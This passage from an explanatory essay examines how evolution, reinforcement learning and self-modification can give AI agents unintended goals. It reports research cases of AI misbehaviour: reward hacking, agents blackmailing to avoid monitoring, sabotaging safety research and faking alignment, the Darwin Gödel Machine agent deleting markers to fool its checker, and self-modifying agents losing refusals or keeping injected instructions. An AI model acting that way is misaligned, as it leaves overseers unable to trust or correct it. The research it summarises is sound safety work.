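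The first reply is stronger. The evolved rewards in these experiments weren't arbitrary, and they usually worked well in environments like those in which they evolved. Singh and colleagues averaged fitness over many arrangements of food and water, so no reward function could score highest just by favouring one corner. Testing in more varied environments removes more of the proxies that work only in some of them. The human example shows that proxies can fail, but not how often they will fail in machines, which people can test in environments of their choosing and select for different reasons.

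An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what its reward function specifies, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. The proxy argument is about an earlier mismatch, between the reward function and the outcome that selection favoured.

### Did the designers write the menu?

One can object that none of these goals was really new, because evolution only selected among goals the researchers had already specified. Singh and colleagues, for example, decided that rewards could depend on hunger and thirst and listed 3,240 possibilities, from which selection picked one.

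The objection is right about how limited these systems were. No agent in the hungry–thirsty world could have evolved a reward for being in a particular room, because location wasn't an input to the reward function. Uchibe and Doya's robots could evolve a reward for the sight of another robot only because the researchers had made that sight an input. Animals' senses also evolve, so natural selection can give them new kinds of things to want.

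However, a designer can make so many goals possible that nobody has examined them all. The evaluation network in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world has 27 inputs, not counting one that is always the same. If each could be only good, bad or unimportant, there would be 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, sets of preferences. The researchers chose the inputs but not the preferences, and they didn't decide in advance which set would survive.

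Whether a goal is new also depends on what it is compared with. The rewards that the researchers defined for the hungry–thirsty world already allowed for a liking for water, so it was not new in that sense. But it was absent from the score they wanted agents to maximise, and the agents pursued it. The comparison with the intended score matters more to people who have to live with a robot, because a robot can cause trouble by pursuing a goal that its designers made possible but did not intend. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes that such a goal amounts to a drive, but that is a separate question.

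Evolution has given machines goals that people didn't choose, but only from a range that people had laid out. To show that evolution can go beyond that range, researchers would need agents that evolve new inputs to their reward functions, or new ways of combining inputs, and then pursue goals that could not have existed at the start.

### Evolving the reward code

A reward function written as a computer program can express a much wider range of rewards, because the program can combine quantities in any way its language allows. Researchers have used a language model to write changes to such programs, as in the Core War experiment.

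The best-known example is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) described in *Eureka: Human-Level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models*. The language model GPT-4 received a task description and the code for a simulated robot's environment, and wrote several reward functions. The system trained a robot with each one, measured how well the robots did the task, and kept the most successful reward function. It returned this function to GPT-4 with statistics from the training, and GPT-4 wrote modified versions for the next round. The reward functions did better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and one helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen.

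Eureka's reward functions were often very different from those the experts had written, so people probably wouldn't have thought of them. But the people running Eureka still specified the task and the measure of success. Eureka kept a reward function only if robots trained with it scored well on that measure, and robots never passed on reward functions by reproducing.

Some tasks, such as driving in a way that passengers would consider good, are hard to score with a formula. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) therefore used people's judgements as the fitness function. A language model again wrote and combined reward functions, people compared the behaviour of the agents trained with them, and the rewards that led to the preferred behaviour survived. People have a more direct part in selection than in Eureka, but the population still adapts to what the judges see, so a reward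 that trained a car to drive well only in the situations they watched could also spread.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated a population in a simple ecosystem and tested an algorithm that updated the agents' reward functions as they learned, without anyone rewriting the rewards by hand. The agents gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but eventually harmed them, and they adjusted to new items in their environment.

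Bailey's agents come closer than Eureka's robots to changing their own goals, because their goals changed while they were living in the environment rather than between rounds of a designer's search. But Bailey still supplied the updating algorithm, and a reward can change during an agent's life without having evolved. Comparing the agents with a population that reproduces at random, as suggested earlier for robots that seek the dark, would help show whether selection played a part.

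## Can learning alone produce behaviour and goals that nobody specified?

A learning agent can acquire an unintended goal even if its reward function stays the same and it never reproduces. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin, and it learned to head for the right-hand end of the level instead. Other learning programs have built shelters and blocked rival drones, although nobody rewarded them for either.

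### How learning resembles evolution

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring rewards. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. A left turn earns 1 point and a right turn earns 0.5, so it earns 0.6 points per turn on average. Under one simple learning rule, each reward makes the action that earned it slightly more likely. If p is the probability of an action, u its reward, ū the average reward and θ the size of the learning step, then the average change in p is

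Δp = θp(u − ū).

If θ is 0.1, the probability of turning left rises from 20% to 20.8%. The same equation describes a population in which types that do better than average become more common. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 proof by Börgers and Sarin that this kind of learning follows the evolutionary equation as the steps become very small. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that choosing an action at random according to an agent's probabilities is equivalent to choosing a random individual from a population whose types occur in the same proportions.

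Most modern agents calculate these probabilities with a neural network, which programmers train by gradient descent. For each connection in the network, the training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower strength would improve the result, then adjusts all the connections a little in the better direction. Evolution makes random changes instead, but the two methods can be surprisingly close. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network whose connection strengths mutate slightly at random. If a mutation reduces the network's error U, the network keeps it. If the mutation increases the error by ΔU, the network keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. For very small mutations of typical size σ, each connection strength x changes, on average over many runs, at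 the rate

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂x.

This is the equation for gradient descent. In a single run there is also random noise.

The correspondence holds for one network with no rivals. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those that also mutate the network's layout, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. In ordinary training, the training program adjusts a network that does badly rather than replacing it with another network's offspring. A tendency to copy itself, like that of the programs in Tierra, would therefore give a network no advantage unless the copying also earned reward. Training usually ends before people use the agent, although some agents keep changing afterwards.

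### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI showed how much behaviour a simple reward can produce. They trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each team had one to three members, who could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all were hidden and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the arena, but they gained nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

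The teams developed six strategies:

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
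| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps. But the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and gripped it could move the box. Some hiders also ran out of the arena behind boxes they used as shields, and agents exploited other small errors in the simulated physics. The seekers on the boxes still did what the reward was meant to encourage, finding the hiders, unlike the evolved program that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list.

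In these experiments, a single network controlled all the hiders and seekers, although each agent acted only on what it could see. The contest therefore resembled an evolutionary arms race, but without two competing populations. Training also worked when each agent had its own network, but it took more games.

The behaviour was new, but it is less clear that the agents had new goals. The hiders may have built shelters only to stay hidden. One could test this by letting the seekers see through boxes. If the hiders kept building, and repaired their shelters when someone pulled a box away, a finished shelter would have become a goal in itself.

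### Why competition keeps creating new problems

An agent that has learned to solve a fixed maze has little left to learn from it, but an opponent that is also learning keeps changing the task. When the seekers learned to use ramps, previously safe shelters stopped working, even though nobody had altered the arena. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, because the learners' own progress determines which problems they face next.

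Learners can create new problems for each other even when they aren't opponents. According to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), drivers in simulated traffic take different paths as they improve, which creates new conflicts for other drivers. The reward covered reaching a destination and avoiding collisions, but not comfort or speed limits, so a driver could score well without driving realistically.

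According to *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), only the range of strategies in the environment and the agents' ability to learn limit this process in theory. In practice, those limits can stop it early. Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that their arena would produce more than six stages. Their agents reached fewer stages when the arena varied less from game to game, and training failed when the network learned from much smaller batches of experience. Competition can also bring back old problems, as it did for the predators and prey in Lausanne.

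In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones against each other in simulation and then transferred the controllers to real drones weighing 32 grams. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for turning sharply. There was no reward for overtaking or blocking, but the drones learned to do both. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide path into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

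Training against an opponent made a clear difference. A drone trained alone with the same basic reward finished none of its 50 three-lap runs on the harder of two tracks when the track had obstacles. Drones trained against an opponent won races on that track, and they won 91% of simulated races on average across all tracks and rivals. They also flew differently when they had competition. On the harder track, one averaged 5.9 metres per second against a working rival but 5.3 after the rival had crashed. This suggests that the drone was pursuing something closer to finishing first than to flying fast.

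However, this skill depended partly on familiar opponents. In three real races against a drone trained by another method, the competitively trained drone crashed every time, twice when it had a clear lead. The other drone wasn't particularly good, but it behaved in ways the first hadn't encountered in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

The drones pursued roughly what their reward specified, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that did not. The agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned a reward.

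During training, the levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal.

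This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in a new situation but pursued a goal that had matched the intended one only in training. Unlike in specification gaming, the reward was correct and the agent scored badly in the test.

The agent might have been heading for the wall, not simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The training method also used a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The two networks had therefore learned different wrong goals, so anyone relying on the critic's ratings would have misjudged where the agent was going.

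When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much less likely to miss it in the test, and more variation helped further. Even agents trained without any variation missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it had some influence on them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

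It isn't always that easy. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Even when the cheese's position varied during training, the agent still headed for the corner unless the cheese could appear over quite a large area. Designers also have to notice that two things coincide before they can separate them.

A misleading goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly in training, either. In a third game, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys had become a proxy for reward, much as the evolved rewards in earlier experiments were proxies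 for fitness.

How can one tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent was trying to maximise some reward, and the other is that it was following fixed responses without any goal. If the agent earns little reward and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

meaning that the path is more likely under the first explanation, they classify the case as goal misgeneralisation. They calculated these probabilities in a small grid. An agent that reliably went to the place where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was only about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and its result depends on which goals the researchers consider possible.

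### Could a trained system search for its own solutions?

The CoinRun agent may have learned only a set of responses that usually took it to the right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training could produce something more capable, a network that searches through possible plans and picks the one that scores best on an objective represented inside the network. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimiser, and others call it an inner optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only because someone designed it to, whereas an inner optimiser would search for ways to achieve its objective.

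Their main argument is that searching helps when situations vary. They offer a simple model in which training can apply a total of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. There are N situations, and each requires different behaviour. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the total. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

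bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and it costs 200 bits to build a network that can contribute 5 by searching. With ten situations, each receives 100 bits if the network doesn't search, but only 80 + 5 = 85 if it does. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 without searching and 8 + 5 = 13 with it. The network has to learn to search only once, and it can then use the skill in every situation.

Searching may also be simpler to represent. A general method for solving mazes can take up less space than a list of every turn in one very long maze, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

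If training produces an inner optimiser, its objective only has to lead to good results in training. An objective such as "reach the end of the level" would have been good enough in CoinRun. In the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues most, a system understands which behaviour training rewards and behaves that way, but only as a means to some other objective. It might behave differently once it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

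The argument has several weak points. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes questionable assumptions. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be useless, so training might never produce a complete one. Similarly, robots in an earlier experiment never evolved reciprocity because it required many mutations that didn't help individually. Fixed responses may also take less computation than a search, which matters if people want the trained network to run quickly.

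The evidence for goal misgeneralisation is direct, but the case for inner optimisers with their own objectives remains mostly theoretical. The 2019 paper predicted that they would appear mainly in more advanced systems and warned that they would be hard to recognise, but it didn't report one that had arisen by accident. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments don't demonstrate one either. Some language models now write out and compare options before they answer, which looks more like search, but the written reasoning doesn't by itself show what objective the model is pursuing.

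### Is human evolution a good guide to training?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their argument with the mismatch between human goals and reproductive success. They describe this as an evocative analogy that is unlikely to withstand close scrutiny.

Other writers go further, arguing that evolution built human brains whose abilities then grew much faster than evolution could have improved them, and that training will similarly produce an inner process that suddenly outpaces the training itself. Pope (2023) rejects this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

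There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. When an animal dies, most of what it learned is lost, and its offspring inherit only its genes. Once people could pass on much more of what they knew, knowledge could accumulate far faster. A network keeps what it has learned from one training step to the next, so it has no such loss to overcome. DNA also shapes a brain only indirectly, and can specify much less of it than gradient descent can of a network, where it sets each connection strength. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this limit on DNA may have favoured compact, general methods such as search, and that ordinary deep learning lacks this particular pressure.

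In the debate recorded in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope defends an example about a fictional car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. We could learn nothing about other carmakers from its accidents, because their accidents would have different causes. The *Response* objects that this standard would rule out most other arguments from comparable cases, since the causes nearly always differ in some way.

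Pope has the better case against sudden leaps in ability, because the argument for them relies on how human abilities grew, and the causes of that growth are largely missing from training. But CoinRun shows directly that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended, so that claim doesn't depend on human evolution. The work by Whitelam and colleagues means that random mutation isn't the important difference between evolution and training, and what people inherit and what is lost when they die matter more.

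### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Developers train language models on large amounts of text and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as programming. If a model earns its reward by passing automatic tests, it may learn to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, a form of specification gaming.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the effects can spread much further. They used reinforcement learning to train models in programming environments with exploitable weaknesses. Models that learned to exploit them also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share their trainers' aims and sabotaged safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study and repeats part of it.

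The most reliable remedy the team tried was telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but they didn't develop the other misbehaviour. This is probably because models associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and permission to cheat weakens that association during training.

Jose and Stastny trained a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, and gave it hints about how to pass them anyway. They measured its behaviour in conversations with an automated auditor and in two invented office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to prevent the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and in the other it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned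 to. Models that had received an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes in the training environment also prevented the rise in misbehaviour.

The researchers also tried to change the model's view of cheating beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then became more favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's answers about cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

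Other results are mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that reward hacking on real programming tasks made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but did not make it broadly malicious. Rewarding a model for giving bad advice, for example about health or car maintenance, did produce broad misbehaviour. So the effects depend on what people reward and perhaps on which model they train.

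This behaviour doesn't show whether the models have new goals. A model with a goal of gaining power might blackmail someone to avoid being monitored, or frame a colleague to gain influence. But so might a model that had learned to imitate an unscrupulous character, whether or not it was pursuing any goal. Researchers could separate these explanations with scenarios in which the unscrupulous choice would reduce the model's influence. A model that sought power would avoid that choice, while one that imitated a villain might still make it.

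Evidence from the models' internal activity fits imitation better. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in models that had learned to misbehave. They suggest that training draws on a pattern the model already contains, because a reward is a single number and carries too little information to specify such broad behaviour from scratch. The Lausanne robots, by contrast, started from random genomes. In one case the change was also easy to undo. After training on insecure code had made a model misbehave, further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misbehaviour completely.

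## What happens to an AI agent's aims when it rewrites itself?

Some AI agents can now rewrite their own code, keep notes that influence what they do next, or retrain their own models. In theory, an agent that could foresee the effects of such changes would reject almost any that gave it a different goal. The agents researchers have tested had no such safeguard. One of them refused 99% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54% after taking notes on how to fix ordinary software problems.

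### Rewriting with proof

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite its own code only when it could prove that the change was useful. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. As *Gödel Machines* describes it, the program starts with a utility function, which scores outcomes, and with axioms that describe this function, the hardware and the program's own code. A component called the proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it would increase expected utility. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code.

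The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search. If one rewrite would raise expected utility from 100 to 110, but another day's search would find a rewrite that raises it to 130, the machine should keep searching. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher, as long as the machine has proved that this is worthwhile.

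The user chooses the utility function, and the machine judges every rewrite by the function it has at the time. Suppose the function measures the floor area a robot cleans, and the robot considers a rewrite that would make it value polished windows instead. The new version might polish windows well and rate its own work highly, but it would clean less floor, so the robot could not prove the rewrite was useful.

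In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) made a similar argument about goal-seeking systems, whether or not they rely on proofs. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to try to improve themselves and protect their utility functions, unless people explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Even with no attachment to its current goal, a system would have reason to protect it if it predicted that changing the goal would stop it from working towards the current one.

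This argument applies only to an agent that represents its goal, foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, and decides accordingly. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun probably did none of these things. Even an agent that does all three can have reason to change its goal. For example, a floor-cleaning robot would serve its present goal by agreeing to become a window polisher if someone offered to clean a hundred floors in return. An agent also protects whatever goal it has, even one its designers specified badly.

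### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to a practical AI system will be beneficial. For example, a seemingly helpful tool for running tests may confuse a programming agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. The effect depends on how a large language model responds, which no known axioms describe. The researchers therefore let agents change themselves and measured the results.

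Unlike a proof, which covers every case its axioms describe, a test covers only the cases that someone tries. If a change causes a serious fault in 1% of tasks, 60 randomly chosen tasks have a 55% chance of missing it (0.99⁶⁰), and 200 have a 13% chance. The test must also be able to detect the fault. A benchmark that counts repaired bugs gives full marks to an agent that repairs every bug but has stopped refusing harmful requests. A Gödel machine would check each rewrite against its existing goal, which a benchmark score does not measure.

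### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system that Zhang and colleagues built starts with a single programming agent, in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. The agent's genome is the code around the model, which contains its instructions, its tools and the order in which it does things. Each round has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Agents that solve more problems are more likely to become parents, and those that already have many offspring are less likely to, but every agent in the archive has a chance.
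2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

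After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems in Python projects, while the original agent solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original agent could view or overwrite only whole files, but its descendants could view particular lines and replace single passages. They also made several attempts at a problem and chose the best.

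The agents also became better at improving themselves. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon slowed. Without the archive, a bad modification made later improvements harder. Among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, scores twice fell below the parent's before rising to new highs, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

Most of the gains carried over to other conditions. When the researchers replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of problems, compared with 19% for the original code. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. This is good evidence that the agents had become better at programming and had not just found weaknesses in one test.

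In another experiment, an agent did find such a weakness. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received very long inputs, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, claiming, for instance, that software had passed tests that the model had never run. Zhang and colleagues wanted the agents to evolve a remedy. The agents' code recorded markers whenever the model really used a tool, and a checker searched the model's own text for these markers, which would show that it had imitated a tool call.

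One agent achieved the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to find. Another agent scored 1.67 without exploiting the checker. It improved how it detected imitated calls and then tried ways to deal with them, such as deleting them from the text.

This is specification gaming, as in Avida, where programs evolved not to copy themselves during a test. The modification replaced the markers with a neater way of recording tool use, so nothing in the code suggests that the agent was trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the checker from the agents, and they found that gaming was more common when it was visible. An agent that can read a checker can look for its weaknesses instead of finding them only by luck, as random mutation does.

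### Is it still breeding?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have argued that some techniques in AI development are "edging closer" to an open setting, and they consider the Darwin Gödel Machine the most innovative of these. They emphasise that it improves not only its scores but also its own ability to write code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their paper and objects that people chose the benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring.

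Boudry is right about the classification. The agents cannot edit the program that maintains the archive and chooses parents, which is outside their code, and switching it off would end all copying. When agents get better at writing code, this changes how variation arises, but that program still chooses the parents.

The experiment with the markers shows how a breeder can still lose some control. People wrote the score, but it depended on records that the agents' own code produced, so a modification could change the score without changing what it was supposed to measure.

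Some other systems let agents change more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. These changes don't create an open setting as long as the systems still use people's benchmarks to choose which agents to copy. A larger step would be to let agents edit the rule for choosing parents, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as future work. An agent that rewrote the rule to always choose its own offspring could then spread whatever its score.

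### What a self-modifying agent can change

Many agents modify themselves without having offspring. Researchers call them "self-evolving", although most of them are closer to learning than to evolution. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, require three things of such an agent. Some measure of success guides the changes, the changes last beyond a single session, and the agent makes them without a person approving each one. It can change several parts of itself:

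- **Weights:** the agent creates its own training material and retrains its model. Nobody can undo this exactly without a saved copy of the old weights.
- **Memory and instructions:** the agent keeps notes or edits its prompts. People can read and delete these.
- **Tools:** the agent writes or downloads programs and uses them again later.
- **Workflow:** the agent rearranges the steps by which models and tools produce an answer.

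Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested all four kinds of change. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, concentrated on what happens as an agent's record of past actions and rewards grows. These are some of the largest losses they measured:

| What changed | Model | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from fixing software | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests for harmful code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
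| Workflow for writing code | Qwen2.5-72B | Requests for harmful code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Record of five easy maths problems | Qwen3-4B, trained to use a programming tool | Hard problems on which it used the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| The same record | The same model | Hard problems solved | 59.2% | 45.2% |

### Agents that stop refusing

The agent in the first row worked through SWE-bench problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights had not changed, so its safety training was still there but had less influence. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%. The length of the notes may also have contributed to the drop in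 refusals, which one could test by giving the agent equally long notes on an unrelated subject.

The workflow result may not involve any change in the model's disposition. An automatic search for a better workflow had produced one that makes three separate attempts and picks one of them. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and a refusal contains little detail. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and a refusal is picked only when all three attempts are refusals, then the agent refuses 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows how an agent can become much less safe while its model behaves exactly as before.

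Retraining has a more lasting effect. Qwen2.5 models that trained on programming problems of their own invention became gradually less safe over 200 steps, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short period of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. After another agent, which operates a computer, trained on tasks based on its recent failures, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

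These agents had lost restraint but had not necessarily acquired a harmful goal. An agent that writes malicious code on request is still doing what its user asks. An agent that caused harm without being asked, and found other ways to do so when someone blocked its first attempt, would be evidence of a new goal.

The results for tools show serious security failures, but they are harder to interpret as drift because there was no earlier, safer version of the agents to compare them with. On average across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of 25 test cases. Agents also had to decide whether to adopt downloaded software that contained hidden malicious code, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of it. When the researchers told the best model to check whether the software was safe, its refusals rose to 69%.

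### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

In the maths experiment, an agent lost 0.2 points if it reasoned directly and 0.7 if it used a programming tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Avoiding the tool was sensible on easy problems, since the tool had to raise the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points to make up for the extra 0.5 points lost. On hard problems, an increase of ten percentage points was enough.

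After five easy problems, the model also used the tool much less on hard ones. This lowered its score, because it saved about 0.2 points per hard problem in deductions for using the tool but lost 0.7 by answering fewer correctly. Han and colleagues describe such changes as a drift towards self-interested strategies. The lower score suggests instead that the agent was applying a habit that worked on easy problems to hard ones, where it didn't work, and had neither adopted a selfish goal nor found a better way to exploit the score.

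The additional training made the agents more prone to losing accuracy. Qwen3-4B without it used the tool on 45.2% of hard problems at first and 24.8% after five easy ones, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. The model that had learned to use the tool was more accurate than the untrained one at first but less accurate by the end. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell from 58.6% to 47.1%. Han and colleagues also studied groups in which agents could copy rule-breaking that had benefited others.

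Shao and colleagues came closer to showing a changed goal with customer-service agents that remembered which actions had earned high ratings. In one simulation of 100 conversations, the agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. The exact timing means little because this was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check.

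The researchers also wrote 40 histories in which a particular action had succeeded, and followed each with a case where the same action would harm the customer or the business. In one, a medical agent that had often succeeded by reassuring people recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases, but no model did so without the histories. The researchers wrote these histories to mislead, so the figure shows how strongly memory can influence an agent but not how often ordinary work produces such memories.

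The refund agent may have been pursuing high ratings instead of good service, which would be a new goal even though nobody had changed its weights. One could test this by introducing customers who give low ratings when they receive refunds they didn't ask for. An agent pursuing high ratings would stop offering these refunds, while one that had only learned a habit would continue. In either case, deleting the notes would probably restore the original behaviour, so any new goal would depend on keeping them.

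These results are consistent with Omohundro's argument, which is about agents that consider how a change would affect their goals. The agents here wrote notes or retrained without first checking whether they would still refuse harmful requests afterwards. The results show that an agent can be capable of modifying itself without being inclined, or able, to protect the aims its developers gave it.

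### How one change leads to another

A malicious instruction hidden on a web page normally affects an agent for one session, but a self-modifying agent may save it as a note. Lin and colleagues describe how the note could then influence which examples the agent selects for retraining. This could make the retrained model worse at recognising malicious instructions, so that it saves more of them.

Whether bad notes keep multiplying depends on how many new ones each produces before someone deletes it. If the average is 1.5, ten bad notes become about 76 after five rounds. If it is 0.5, there will probably be none left. People can therefore stop the spread without catching every bad note, if they delete them quickly enough.

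Some changes are hard to reverse because they are useful. If an agent writes a tool that helps it complete tasks but has a security flaw, it will keep using the tool and may build others on top of it. An agent that can edit its own workflow may also remove a safety check that slows it down, much as the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers.

Lin and colleagues tested how long attacks last in Hermes, an open-source system designed to modify itself, and all 40 of their malicious inputs persisted. Restarting such an agent may therefore not restore its earlier behaviour, because the restarted agent reads the same notes and uses the same tools. The attacks were deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would go wrong by itself.

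### Blind and directed variation

Mutations in Tierra were blind, meaning they occurred whether or not they would help. An agent that reads the logs of its failures and writes a correction produces directed variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how quickly populations adapt with blind and directed variation.

In the model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and only individuals that chose the matching action leave offspring. A population that always chose the same action would die out the first time the other state occurred. In the long run, it grows fastest if the share of individuals choosing an action equals the probability that the action will succeed. If the probability is p and the share is f, the growth lost per generation is

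p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

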